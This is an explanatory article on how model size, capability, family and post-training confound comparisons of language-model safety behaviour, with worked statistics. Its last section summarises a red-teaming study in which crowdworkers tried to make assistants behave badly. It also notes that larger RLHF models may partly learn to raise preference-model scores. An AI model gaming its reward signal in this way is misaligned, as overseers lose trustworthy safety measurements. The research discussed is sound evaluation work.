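# Comparing Language Models of Different Sizes: How Capability, Family and Training Confound Safety and Behaviour Comparisons

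## What a language model's size is, and what else differs between models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then usually tunes it to act as an assistant. Developers release these models in many sizes, and two models of different sizes nearly always differ in other ways as well. Researchers who study model behaviour (how often a model refuses a request, flatters the user, deceives, or helps with something harmful) often compare their results by model size and attribute the differences to size, but any of the other differences between the models could be the real cause.

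In a hypothetical but typical comparison, a researcher sends the same 500 harmful requests to two models from different developers, an 8B model (one with eight billion learned weights) and a 70B model. The 8B model gives a harmful answer 150 times (30%) and the 70B model 60 times (12%). Size alone might explain the difference. Or the 70B model might be more capable, and so better at spotting a harmful request in innocent wording, in which case a better-trained 8B model would do just as well. The difference might also come from the model family, since the two developers collected different training text and one may have filtered out most of the dangerous chemistry. Or it might come from post-training, the tuning that follows the text-prediction stage, if the second developer put more work into teaching its model to refuse. The two percentages fit all four explanations equally well, so they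 don't show whether the first developer can fix its 8B model by retuning it. Retuning would work if the cause is post-training, but not if it is size.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the network's predictions. A model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of parameters it has. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of training tokens is the amount of text the model processes during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

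Together these two numbers give the training compute, meaning the amount of arithmetic that pretraining takes:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the parameter count, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, which is 2. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, which is another 4.

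Now take two 8B models, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1 \times 10^{12}) = 4.8 \times 10^{22}$$

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Both models have the same horizontal position on a chart that plots parameter count along the bottom, but training the second took fifteen times as much compute, the same amount as training a 120B model on 1 trillion tokens.

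Real models vary by more than that. The commentator Alan D. Thompson, who tracks the ratio of training tokens to parameters, lists 1.7 for a well-known 2020 study of scaling, 20 for its 2022 successor, and 80,000 for a 2026 model called LFM2.5-350M. If the last figure is right, LFM2.5-350M trained its 350 million parameters on about 28 trillion tokens and, by the formula, used more compute than the first of the two 8B models above, which is about twenty times its size.

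### Why size is only a rough guide to capability

Over a wide enough range, size tracks capability quite strongly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at statistical methods that try to extract a few underlying capabilities from a large table of benchmark scores. The main "capability" they extracted tended to be a proxy for parameter count. To fix this, Kearns separates the score on a test, the capability the test is supposed to measure, and the scale of the model, which affects capability but is not the same thing.

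Size can be a very misleading guide to how any two models compare in capability, though, partly because their release dates may differ. Data and training methods keep improving, so newer models tend to be more capable for their size. According to the "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so a 7B model from 2026 matches a 70B model from 2023 on reasoning tests.

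That law has an important exception. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from the familiar to the very obscure (the founding years of minor institutions, the research areas of little-known computer scientists), and put them to models of known size. Newer models did not score measurably higher than older models with the same number of parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two readers reran the analysis and found many problems with the paper, but this result held under every variation they tried. A small recent model may therefore reason as well as a large old one but recall far fewer facts, so whether the two count as equally capable depends on the test.

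Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The chapter credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But "Think" in the name marks a model with reasoning training, so the data can't be the full explanation. "Comparable" also overstates the result on some benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Stanford HAI shows OLMo 3 at 78.1% and every other model on the chart above 91%.

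Distillation makes size an even weaker guide to a model's capability and behaviour. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", using either text that the teacher wrote or the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. These outputs provide a richer training signal than raw web text, and the student is often more capable than expected for its size. It can also pick up the teacher's behaviour, so an 8B student may resemble its 400B teacher in how and when it refuses.

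Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes. In a dense model, every weight helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its weights into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are the ones that any single token uses. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is named for its 397B total and 17B active parameters. It does less arithmetic per token than its dense sibling Qwen3.5-27B, because the *N* in the compute formula is the active count for a mixture-of-experts model, but it needs roughly fifteen times the storage.

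The right measure of size for comparing models probably depends on the behaviour being compared. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predicted factual recall better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how well models recall famous books, and by that measure the 397B Qwen model performs like a dense model of about 156B. Its total, active and dense-equivalent parameter counts are all defensible measures of its size, and the largest is more than twenty times the smallest.

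Quantization stores each weight at lower precision without changing the parameter count. A 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding usually reduces capability somewhat and can also change behaviour. Researchers who use a model through a hosting company may not know which version they are getting. Li cites work by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs measurably different from those of the original weights.

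A model's performance also depends on how it is used. Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this off or limit it, which can change a model's performance without changing its weights. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave school mathematics problems in 15 languages to open models of many sizes, some of them with reasoning both on and off, and jointly estimated the effects of size and reasoning. In log-odds of a correct answer, size had a coefficient of about 1.8 and reasoning 0.67, and reasoning helped larger models less. Reasoning improves recall of obscure facts much less. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 percentage points, with no improvement in 12 of them.

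Language matters as well. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a 32B model working in Marathi performs like a 10B model working in English.

### From base model to assistant

The usual training stages after pretraining all change a model's behaviour without changing its parameter count. For example, they can change how a model responds when a user asks how to pick a lock.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the question, it might continue with a how-to article, a list of similar questions, or a forum thread where someone suggests calling a locksmith. It has no settled policy on refusing because it hasn't been trained to act as an assistant answering a user. A refusal rate is therefore a slightly odd measure for a base model and depends heavily on how the researcher words the prompt.

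All training after this is post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on examples of requests paired with good replies. The resulting model, called an instruct model, answers the lock question by explaining how to pick a lock. Whether it refuses any requests depends largely on whether the examples included refusals.

The next stage is commonly reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model towards answers that score well. This stage shapes the model's tone, its caution and what it will help with. After it, the same question might get an explanation with a reminder to practise only on locks you own, or a refusal if the raters' guidelines were strict. Because people tend to like answers that agree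 with them, RLHF can also reward flattery. Developers often add safety tuning, which applies similar methods to harmful requests. Models labelled "instruct" have often been through all of these stages, so you can't tell much from the label alone about how a model was trained.

Reasoning training is the newest of the common stages. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewards correct answers. In the process, the model learns to produce long stretches of working before its final answer. This training mainly affects capability, but the model also works through requests unrelated to mathematics. For the lock question, it may consider who is likely to be asking and why before replying. That could make refusals more accurate, or it could lead the model to justify answering something it would otherwise have refused. Measuring such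 post-training effects requires experiments that hold model size fixed.

### Family, generation, capability and propensity

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name and generation, usually in several sizes and with related data and methods. A generation is one round of such releases. Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 are successive generations from Alibaba, so they count as three families. The grouping is useful because models in a family share much of how they were made. Enevoldsen and colleagues include a term for family in their statistical analysis to account for whatever its members have in common, such as pretraining text, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and post-training recipe.

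Models of the same size can belong to different families. Among the 19 dense models that Nikolić uses for calibration, three have 27B parameters: Google's Gemma 2, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A study that grouped models into size bands would put these three together, though they come from two companies and three generations. A model's family can also be unclear. Hermes 3 405B, also on the list, was built by Nous Research from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta did the pretraining but not the post-training, so if Hermes behaves differently from Meta's own version, neither size nor pretraining can be the reason.

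A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in more than one way. Most safety questions are about propensity, but most safety scores also partly reflect capability. In the opening example, the 8B model gave no harmful answer to 350 of the 500 requests. Some of those were presumably refusals, but others may have been failed attempts, such as confident instructions for a synthesis that would never work. If the grader counts only usable help as harmful, it gives a failed attempt the same mark as a refusal. A larger model could then refuse more often and still score as more harmful because more of its attempts succeed.

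### Whose sizes are public

The size of an open-weight model is public because anyone can download its weights and count them. Open-weight models include the main releases of several Chinese developers, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters), Z.ai's GLM-5 (744 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (670 billion). They also include Large 4, a 1-trillion-parameter model whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

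The sizes of the leading closed models are mostly undisclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI. Google publishes sizes for its open Gemma models but not for Gemini. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and gave six of them (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. One exception is xAI's Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk announced is built on a base of 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

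Studies that need to know models' sizes can't include the most capable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Even when a model's size is known, its training may not be. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data and training compute among the things companies are most secretive about. When a developer doesn't report compute, the research group Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware used or from the model's architecture and data. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark performance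 when neither method is possible. Estimates inferred this way can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are themselves based on capability.

Outsiders have also tried to estimate the hidden parameter counts. The older method uses speed and price, and assumes that bigger models generate text more slowly and cost more to run. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has around 400B parameters, based on a speed of about 60 tokens per second and a price of $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* cites a reported 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. But speed and price also depend on hardware and profit margins, and according to Thompson, running costs follow active parameters, so the method is a poor way to estimate the total.

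The newer approach estimates a model's size by testing what it remembers. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts and checked how often they produced the right next word. For dense open models, the estimates were always within a factor of two of the real size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a loose minimum, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the real size across 16 such models. Li uses the obscure-fact questions instead, and gives a central estimate with a range from about a third of that figure to three times it.

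| Model | Nikolić: at least | Li: estimate | Li: 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433B | 1.6T | 503B to 5.1T |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405B | 766B | 240B to 2.5T |
| GPT-5.4 | 111B | 1.1T | 334B to 3.4T |
| GPT-4.1 | 111B | 2.2T | 677B to 6.9T |

The columns suggest opposite orders. GPT-4.1 comes out far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one method and nearly three times as large on the other. The columns don't strictly contradict each other, because a minimum doesn't rule out a larger size, but we can't safely tell from them which model is bigger.

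The fact-based estimates are also sensitive to the choice of questions and scoring method. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The LessWrong re-analysis removed ambiguous questions and corrected a scoring step that didn't match the paper's own description, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied with estimates ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring choices, and agreed that the method can't yet reliably size closed models. The estimate in the revised paper is 4.7 trillion, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

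Refusals also lower the estimate, which is a worse problem for anyone studying safety behaviour. A model that declines to answer an obscure question scores zero, just like one that doesn't know the answer. Li estimates Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538B and Opus 4.8 at 236B, and attributes the fall to the later models refusing more often, not to their being smaller. The same distortion appears in open models, whose sizes are known. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109B parameters but is estimated at about 18B, which Li suspects is due to heavy refusal training. A researcher who plotted refusal rates against sizes estimated this way would find that smaller models refuse more, even if size had no effect on refusals.

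## What grouping models by size controls for, and what it leaves uncontrolled

Researchers usually control for size by sorting models into bands of parameter count, such as 7B to 13B, and comparing models within a band. Statisticians call this matching, which means comparing cases that are alike in one respect to find out whether another factor matters. Size bands match models only on parameter count, and only roughly. If one model in the 7B to 13B band refuses far more often than another, parameter count is probably not the reason, but the two models can still differ widely in training text, post-training and release date.

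Researchers also compare the average of all models in the small band with the average of all models in the large band, and attribute the difference to size. This comparison does not match the models on any characteristic. The two bands can contain different families, which causes most of the problems described below.

### Why researchers use size bands

The most practical reason to group models by size is hardware. A model's weights have to fit in memory, so parameter count largely determines which machines can run it and how much it costs to run. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) sorts about 1,500 open models into seven size bands to track downloads, and attributes the long popularity of 32B and 70B models to common hardware configurations.

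People also tend to choose among models of similar size for the same jobs. Lambert and Brand gave 7B to 9B models their own band because so many popular models are that size, and the band accounts for a third of the downloads they tracked. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models, and noted that people most often run small models on their own machines. Researchers who care about what people run at home, out of reach of any company's filters, therefore have a good reason to compare small models with one another.

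The last reason is that models of similar size should be roughly similar in capability, though how similar depends on the capability. In Li's tests, accuracy on obscure facts rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 7B to 13B is about a quarter of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it should add only about 4 points. A narrow size band therefore matches models fairly well on factual recall, which doesn't improve with release date.

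Grouping models by size is a much worse control for reasoning, which improves across releases even at a fixed size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), the original paper on the trend, estimated that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months among the best open base models, a gain of about twelvefold in a year. Two 8B models released a year apart, each the best of its time, could then differ in reasoning as much as an 8B and a 100B model of the same generation, even though they would fall in the same size band.

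### Where the bands begin and end

Researchers have no agreed boundaries between size groups. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of research on energy use, draws them much lower than *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI does workplace tasks. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, uses a third set of boundaries, and Aubakirova and colleagues use a fourth.

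| Source | Small | Medium | An 8B model | A 32B model | A 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* | up to 7B | 8B to 30B | medium | large | large |
| Hazra and colleagues | under 8B | 12B to 34B | small | medium | large |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | under 15B | 15B to 70B | small | medium | large |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | typically under 20B | typically 30B to 120B | small | medium | medium |

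So if two studies both find that medium models behave worst, they may be talking about different models.

Mixture-of-experts models make the boundaries between size bands even less reliable, because their size can be measured by total or active parameters. Lambert and Brand classify models by total parameters, which puts DeepSeek-R1 (671B total, 37B active) in their top band. By active parameters it would fall three bands lower, among models of 10B to 50B. Hazra and colleagues count Mixtral 8x7B as medium. Its 47B total parameters exceed their stated limit for that band, but their main results table extends the band to 47B.

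Closed models have no published size, so *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* groups them by "comparable proprietary tiers", with Claude Sonnet 4 as medium and GPT-5-mini as small. These tiers may be a sensible guide to how products are sold, but a developer could move a model from one tier to another by changing its price, without changing its parameter count.

### Differences inside a band

Even with agreed boundaries, models in the same band can differ widely in capability. *Safety4DM* (2026) tests 17 language models, from 0.6B to 32B, in a system that answers questions about a live map of road hazards. The Qwen3 family first passed 90% accuracy at 4B, DeepSeek-R1 at 14B and Gemma 3 only at 27B. The 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 got 46.9% right, about half the score of the 4B Qwen3 model, yet a band of "models under 8B" would contain both. The gap between families closed quickly above 14B, so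 on this task the models in a band of larger sizes would be much more closely matched than those in a band of small ones.

Models of nearly the same size can also behave differently. Hazra and colleagues measured how often ten open models and one closed one harmed a student's learning in eleven ways, such as encouraging the student to skip the thinking or presenting claims as beyond question. For single questions in physics, the simple average of the eleven rates is 71% for Llama 3.1 70B and 58% for Qwen2.5 72B. These are the only two models in the large band, and they differ by 13 points, while the averages for the medium and large bands differ by less than 1 point. Phi-3, with about 4B parameters, averages 68%, slightly better than the 70B Llama.

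The bands also contain different families. Phi-3 appears only in the small band and Yi only in the medium one, and Qwen2.5 is the only family in all three. The average harm rate falls by about 9 points from the small band to the medium one, but some of that fall comes from the change in developers. This is hard to avoid, because developers don't all release the same range of sizes. Lambert and Brand describe Alibaba as releasing Qwen models in many sizes, while DeepSeek's most-used releases are very large mixture-of-experts models.

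Hazra and colleagues seem to have been aware of the problem, because they tested the effect of scale only within Qwen2.5. They report that the 72B model had a lower harm rate than the 7B model on 17 of 33 combinations of subject and type of harm, and a higher rate on 14, and conclude that scale does not predict safety. In a recount from their table of single-question results, the 72B model's rate was lower on 22 combinations, higher on 10 and tied on one. The larger model therefore did better than their conclusion suggests, although in mathematics it did worse on six of the eleven types of harm.

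### How a pooled trend can point the wrong way

An invented example shows how badly a size comparison can mislead when model families cover different sizes. Family A has models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters, and family B has models of 8B, 30B and 70B. A researcher sends all six the same harmful requests and records the percentage of unsafe answers.

| | 1B | 3B | 8B | 30B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
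| Family A | 10% | 8% | 6% | | |
| Family B | | | 34% | 31% | 28% |

Suppose the researcher splits the models at 10B. The four smaller models have an average unsafe rate of (10 + 8 + 6 + 34) / 4 = 14.5%, and the two larger ones (31 + 28) / 2 = 29.5%. The larger models look about twice as unsafe because both come from family B. Within each family, the unsafe rate falls at every step up in size, by at most 6 points in total. At 8B, the one size both families share, the families differ by 28 points.

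Choosing a different boundary doesn't help, because the larger band still comes out worse. The smaller and larger bands average 9% and 24.75% with a split at 5B, and 17.8% and 28% with a split at 50B.

This reversal, in which a trend present in every group disappears or flips when the groups are combined, is Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the statistician Colin Blyth gave it that name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018), a paper about social data, gives a simple check for it, which is to fit one line to all the data and a separate line to each group, then compare the signs of the slopes. In the example, the line through all six models rises by 12.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, while the line for family A falls by 4.4 points and the line for family B by 6.3.

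A similar pattern has appeared in real collections of trained language models. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) examined whether measurements of a translation model's weights could predict how well it translates. The researchers varied the amount of data, the depth of the network and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). When the collection included models trained with unusually high learning rates, the overall trend could be the opposite of the trends within groups.

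Bands work somewhat better for comparing families. Among models under 10B, family A averages 8% and family B's only model is at 34%, a gap of 26 points. This slightly understates the 28-point gap at equal size, because family A's models in that band are mostly smaller than 8B and smaller models are less safe. Family A has no models above 10B, so the families can't be compared in that band.

### Regression with a term for each family

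Regression can use the exact sizes and account for family at the same time. For the invented example, the equation is

$$\text{unsafe rate} = a_{\text{family}} + b \log_{10} N$$

where *N* is the parameter count, each family has its own starting level *a*, and all families share one slope *b*. The logarithm means that going from 1B to 10B counts as much as going from 10B to 100B. The best fit has *b* = −5.4, so a tenfold increase in size goes with an unsafe rate 5.4 points lower, and puts family B 28 points above family A at any given size. Without the family terms, the same equation gives the misleading slope of +12.7. (With real percentages it is better to model the log-odds, because a straight line eventually predicts rates below zero.)

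The choice of what to share between families matters quite a lot. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, faced it when predicting benchmark scores for 30 model families. Some earlier scaling laws had no family terms, which made them inaccurate. Others gave every family its own starting level and its own slope, which is hard to estimate when most families have only three to five models. *Sloth* takes the middle course, with separate starting levels and shared slopes:

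$$\theta = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \beta_1 \log s + \beta_2 \log t + \beta_3 \log s \log t$$

Here θ is a skill such as reasoning, *s* is the parameter count and *t* is the number of training tokens. The last term lets the benefit of more parameters depend on *t*. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret α as a family's efficiency at turning compute into skill, and say it absorbs everything else specific to the family, including data quality and post-training. They also treat the base and instruct versions of a model as separate families. A study of safety behaviour has even more reason to do this, because most refusals come from post-training.

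In the invented example, the family term shows that B is 28 points less safe than A at equal size, but it can't show whether the gap comes from the data or the safety tuning because it absorbs both.

In Enevoldsen and colleagues' study of mathematics problems, the size coefficient of 1.77 equals about 0.95 log-odds of a correct answer for each doubling of parameters. The families' starting levels had a standard deviation of 1.31, so moving from an average family to one a standard deviation better had about the same effect as having 2.6 times as many parameters. That is more than the full range of a 7B to 13B band, where the largest model has less than twice the parameters of the smallest. These figures are for capability, and family differences in safety behaviour could be larger or smaller.

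Regression has weaknesses of its own:

- It assumes a shape. If behaviour changes abruptly at some size, a straight line will hide it, while a plot of band averages might show it.
- It extrapolates. The equation above predicts that a 1B model from family B would be unsafe 39% of the time, though family B has no model smaller than 8B.
- A family with only one model says nothing about the slope, because its own starting level can fit that model perfectly.
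- Family terms remove only what a family's models have in common. If a developer distilled its 8B model from its 70B model, or spent longer on the safety tuning of its flagship, the slope will include those differences as well as size.
- Individual models can be far from the prediction. Enevoldsen and colleagues' equation implied that Apertus-70B would get 75% of the English problems right, and it got 23%.

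Regression with family terms also needs to avoid treating several models from one family as independent evidence. Even so, when the sizes are known and several families come in more than one size, it is a better default than comparing the averages of size bands. Bands remain useful for describing what people use and for a first look at the data.

### Confounders and mediators

Whether to adjust for a factor depends on its place in the chain of causes. In the invented example, family is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates or hides an association between them. Family affects both because the developer decides which sizes to release and how to train them. Estimating the effect of size therefore requires adjusting for family.

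*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) presents a causal diagram of the human-like biases that language models show in decisions, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. In the diagram, pretraining shapes a hidden tendency, and the fine-tuning data and random seed affect how that tendency shows up in answers. The seed sets things like the order of the training examples, so even two models with the same size and recipe can behave somewhat differently by chance.

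Their diagram leaves out size. Adding it, along with capability, gives roughly these paths:

- **Developer to everything else.** The developer chooses the size, the data and the post-training.
- **Size to capability to behaviour.** A larger model is usually more capable, and so may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request. It may also be better at carrying one out.
- **Size to data.** With a fixed compute budget, ten times the parameters leaves enough for only a tenth of the training tokens.
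- **Size to post-training.** A developer may train its small model on the large one's answers, or tune the two with different amounts of care.
- **Data and post-training to behaviour.** Both can act directly, for example through examples of refusals, or indirectly by making the model more capable.

Some differences between models can be either a consequence of size or the result of a confounder. If a developer trained its larger model on less text because the model was larger, the shortage of text is a consequence of size. If the two models differ in training text only because one came out a year later, release date is a confounder. Published information is often not enough to tell which was the case.

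For questions about size, capability is mostly a mediator, a factor through which size has its effect, as in Kearns' model of benchmark scores. Size can also affect safety behaviour in other ways, and greater capability need not always make answers safer. In Hazra and colleagues' Qwen2.5 results, harm from false or misleading content was lower at 72B than at 7B in all three subjects, as you would expect from a more knowledgeable model. But harm from straying from the lesson's goal rose from 57% to 92% in mathematics.

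Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect you are trying to measure. Suppose, in another invented case, that a tenfold increase in size raises a capability score by 20 points, and that each of those points lowers the unsafe rate by half a percentage point. The path through capability then lowers the unsafe rate by 10 points. Suppose also that the larger model has memorised more dangerous details, which the capability score doesn't pick up, and that this raises the unsafe rate by 4 points. Then:

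$$\underbrace{-6}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-10}_{\text{through capability}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{direct effect}}$$

A regression on size and family estimates the total effect of size, −6. Adding the capability score changes the size coefficient to +4. Using the same models and without error, one researcher could therefore report that larger models are safer and another that they are more dangerous. The first estimated the effect of size when capability rises with it, and the second estimated the effect of size with capability held fixed. The second effect is "direct" only in the sense that it does not act through this particular score. A better capability test that also measured recall of dangerous details would shrink it.

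*The curse of dimensionality*, an epidemiological study of animal-related risks for childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, gives a rule that applies here. If A affects both Z and the outcome, and Z also affects the outcome, then estimating the effect of Z requires adjusting for A, but estimating the effect of A requires leaving Z out. If A is size and Z is capability, a researcher who wants both effects needs two regressions. Reading both effects off one regression is a mistake, but apparently a common one. *Not always towards the null* cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors had adjusted every factor for all the others.

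The mistake is likely to be large for language models. In the simulations in *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect*, the resulting bias depended more on how strongly the cause affected the mediator than on how strongly the mediator affected the outcome. Here the cause is size and the mediator is capability, and the link between them is among the strongest in the field.

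### Same size or same capability

Matching on size and matching on capability therefore suit different purposes. Matching on size helps a company that has one graphics card and wants the safest model of the size it can run. A company that needs 90% accuracy on its task, and can pay for whatever hardware that takes, needs to compare the safety of models that reach 90%. In the road-hazard tests, those models would be Qwen3 4B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 3 27B, which would not all fall in the same size band under most of the boundaries above.

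Matching models on capability can mislead, as a well-known puzzle about birth weight illustrates. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to be underweight, and underweight babies are more likely to die. Yet among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers don't. The usual explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is underweight, the cause is something other than smoking, and often something more dangerous.

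Matching an 8B model with a 70B model that has the same benchmark scores equalises capability, but it does so by pairing a good small model with a poor large one. The 70B model may be old, or its developer may have trained it badly, and a developer that was careless about pretraining may have been careless about safety tuning too. If the 70B model turns out to be less safe, its size may have nothing to do with it. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would also have to measure and adjust for the things that affect both capability and safety, such as release date and training quality. Training quality is particularly hard to measure from outside.

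### When not to adjust at all

Adjusting for capability is unnecessary when the question is only which of two deployed systems does more harm. A hospital choosing between two assistants for its patients should compare their harm rates with the filters, instructions and reasoning settings it would actually use. If the larger one gives dangerous advice twice as often, patients face that higher risk even if the difference disappears after adjusting for capability. Adjustment is useful for finding out why the systems differ, or what would happen if a developer changed one of them.

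The requests still need to be comparable. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up more than half of the use of open models on OpenRouter, so harm rates taken from logs partly reflect what people ask for. The hospital should test both assistants on the requests its own patients are likely to make. Estimating total harm to society is harder because it also requires knowing how many people use each model, and much of the use of small models happens on private machines where nobody counts it.

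A raw harm rate combines two things that can move in opposite directions. For a harmful request that takes some skill to fulfil, harm happens only if the model attempts the task and the attempt succeeds. In general,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attempt}) + P(\text{no attempt}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no attempt})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". If a model that doesn't attempt the task does no harm, the last term is zero, which leaves

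$$\text{harm rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{success rate given an attempt}$$

If a small model attempts 60% of harmful requests and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, its harm rate is 0.60 × 0.10 = 6%. If a large model attempts only 15% but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, its harm rate is 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. The large model does harm twice as often, even though it attempts a quarter as many requests, because its attempts are eight times as likely to succeed.

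The large model is safer only in the sense that it attempts harm less often, since it does more harm overall. The small model's harm rate is low because the model is incompetent, and a developer who improves its general capability without improving its refusals will lose that protection. If the small model became as capable as the large one and attempted harm just as often as it does now, its harm rate would rise from 6% to 48%. To get the large model's harm rate down to 6%, its developer would have to halve its attempt rate to 7.5%.

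A single harm rate doesn't separate how often a model attempts something harmful from how often its attempts succeed. Estimating the two requires tests that distinguish refusals from failed attempts. How much this matters depends on the harm. Almost any model that attempts to insult or flatter someone will succeed, so for those behaviours the harm rate is close to the attempt rate at nearly every size. For help with a difficult chemical synthesis or a cyberattack, success rates vary enormously between models, so a low harm rate may be a poor indication of how often a model attempts to help.

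## Experiments that vary size under one training recipe

The most direct way to keep model family from confounding a size comparison is to train the models specifically for it. A team trains models of several sizes on the same text with the same methods, then gives them all the same behavioural test. If the largest model refuses twice as often as the smallest, the developer, release date and training text can't explain the difference, because all the models share them.

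Models of different sizes trained with one recipe still differ in capability, so comparing them estimates the total effect of size, including the part caused by differences in capability. Researchers also have to choose between training every model on the same number of tokens, which takes more compute for the larger models, and giving every model the same compute, which means training the larger ones on less text.

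### Three sizes and four kinds of assistant

An early series from Anthropic is still one of the best designed. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, crossed three sizes (2.7B, 13B and 52B) with four ways of turning a language model into an assistant:

- a plain model, with one sample conversation in its prompt to show the format
- a prompted model, with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless
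- rejection sampling, in which the prompted model writes sixteen replies and a preference model (a second model that scores replies for harm) picks the two least harmful
- RLHF, using the same preference model

The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers to red-team these assistants, which means trying to make them behave badly in conversation. They assigned workers to models at random without telling them which one they had. They measured harm in two ways across 38,961 attempts. The worker rated each attempt's success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored the assistant's worst reply in the conversation.

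By the preference model's score, RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other three kinds, including plain models, showed no trend. Whether larger models appeared safer therefore depended on which kind was tested. Rejection sampling did best overall, partly because it favoured evasive answers, though at 52B the RLHF model scored just as well.

There is reason to doubt the size trend for RLHF. It appears only in the preference model's scores, while the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant. RLHF trains models to raise this kind of score, so the trend may partly reflect larger models being better at raising it. In addition, the 2.7B assistant learned from a 2.7B preference model and the 52B assistant from a 52B one, so the largest assistant probably had a better preference model as well as more parameters.

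However, the human ratings were noisy enough to hide a real trend. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's skill and for how harmful the attempted topic was, the main results held.

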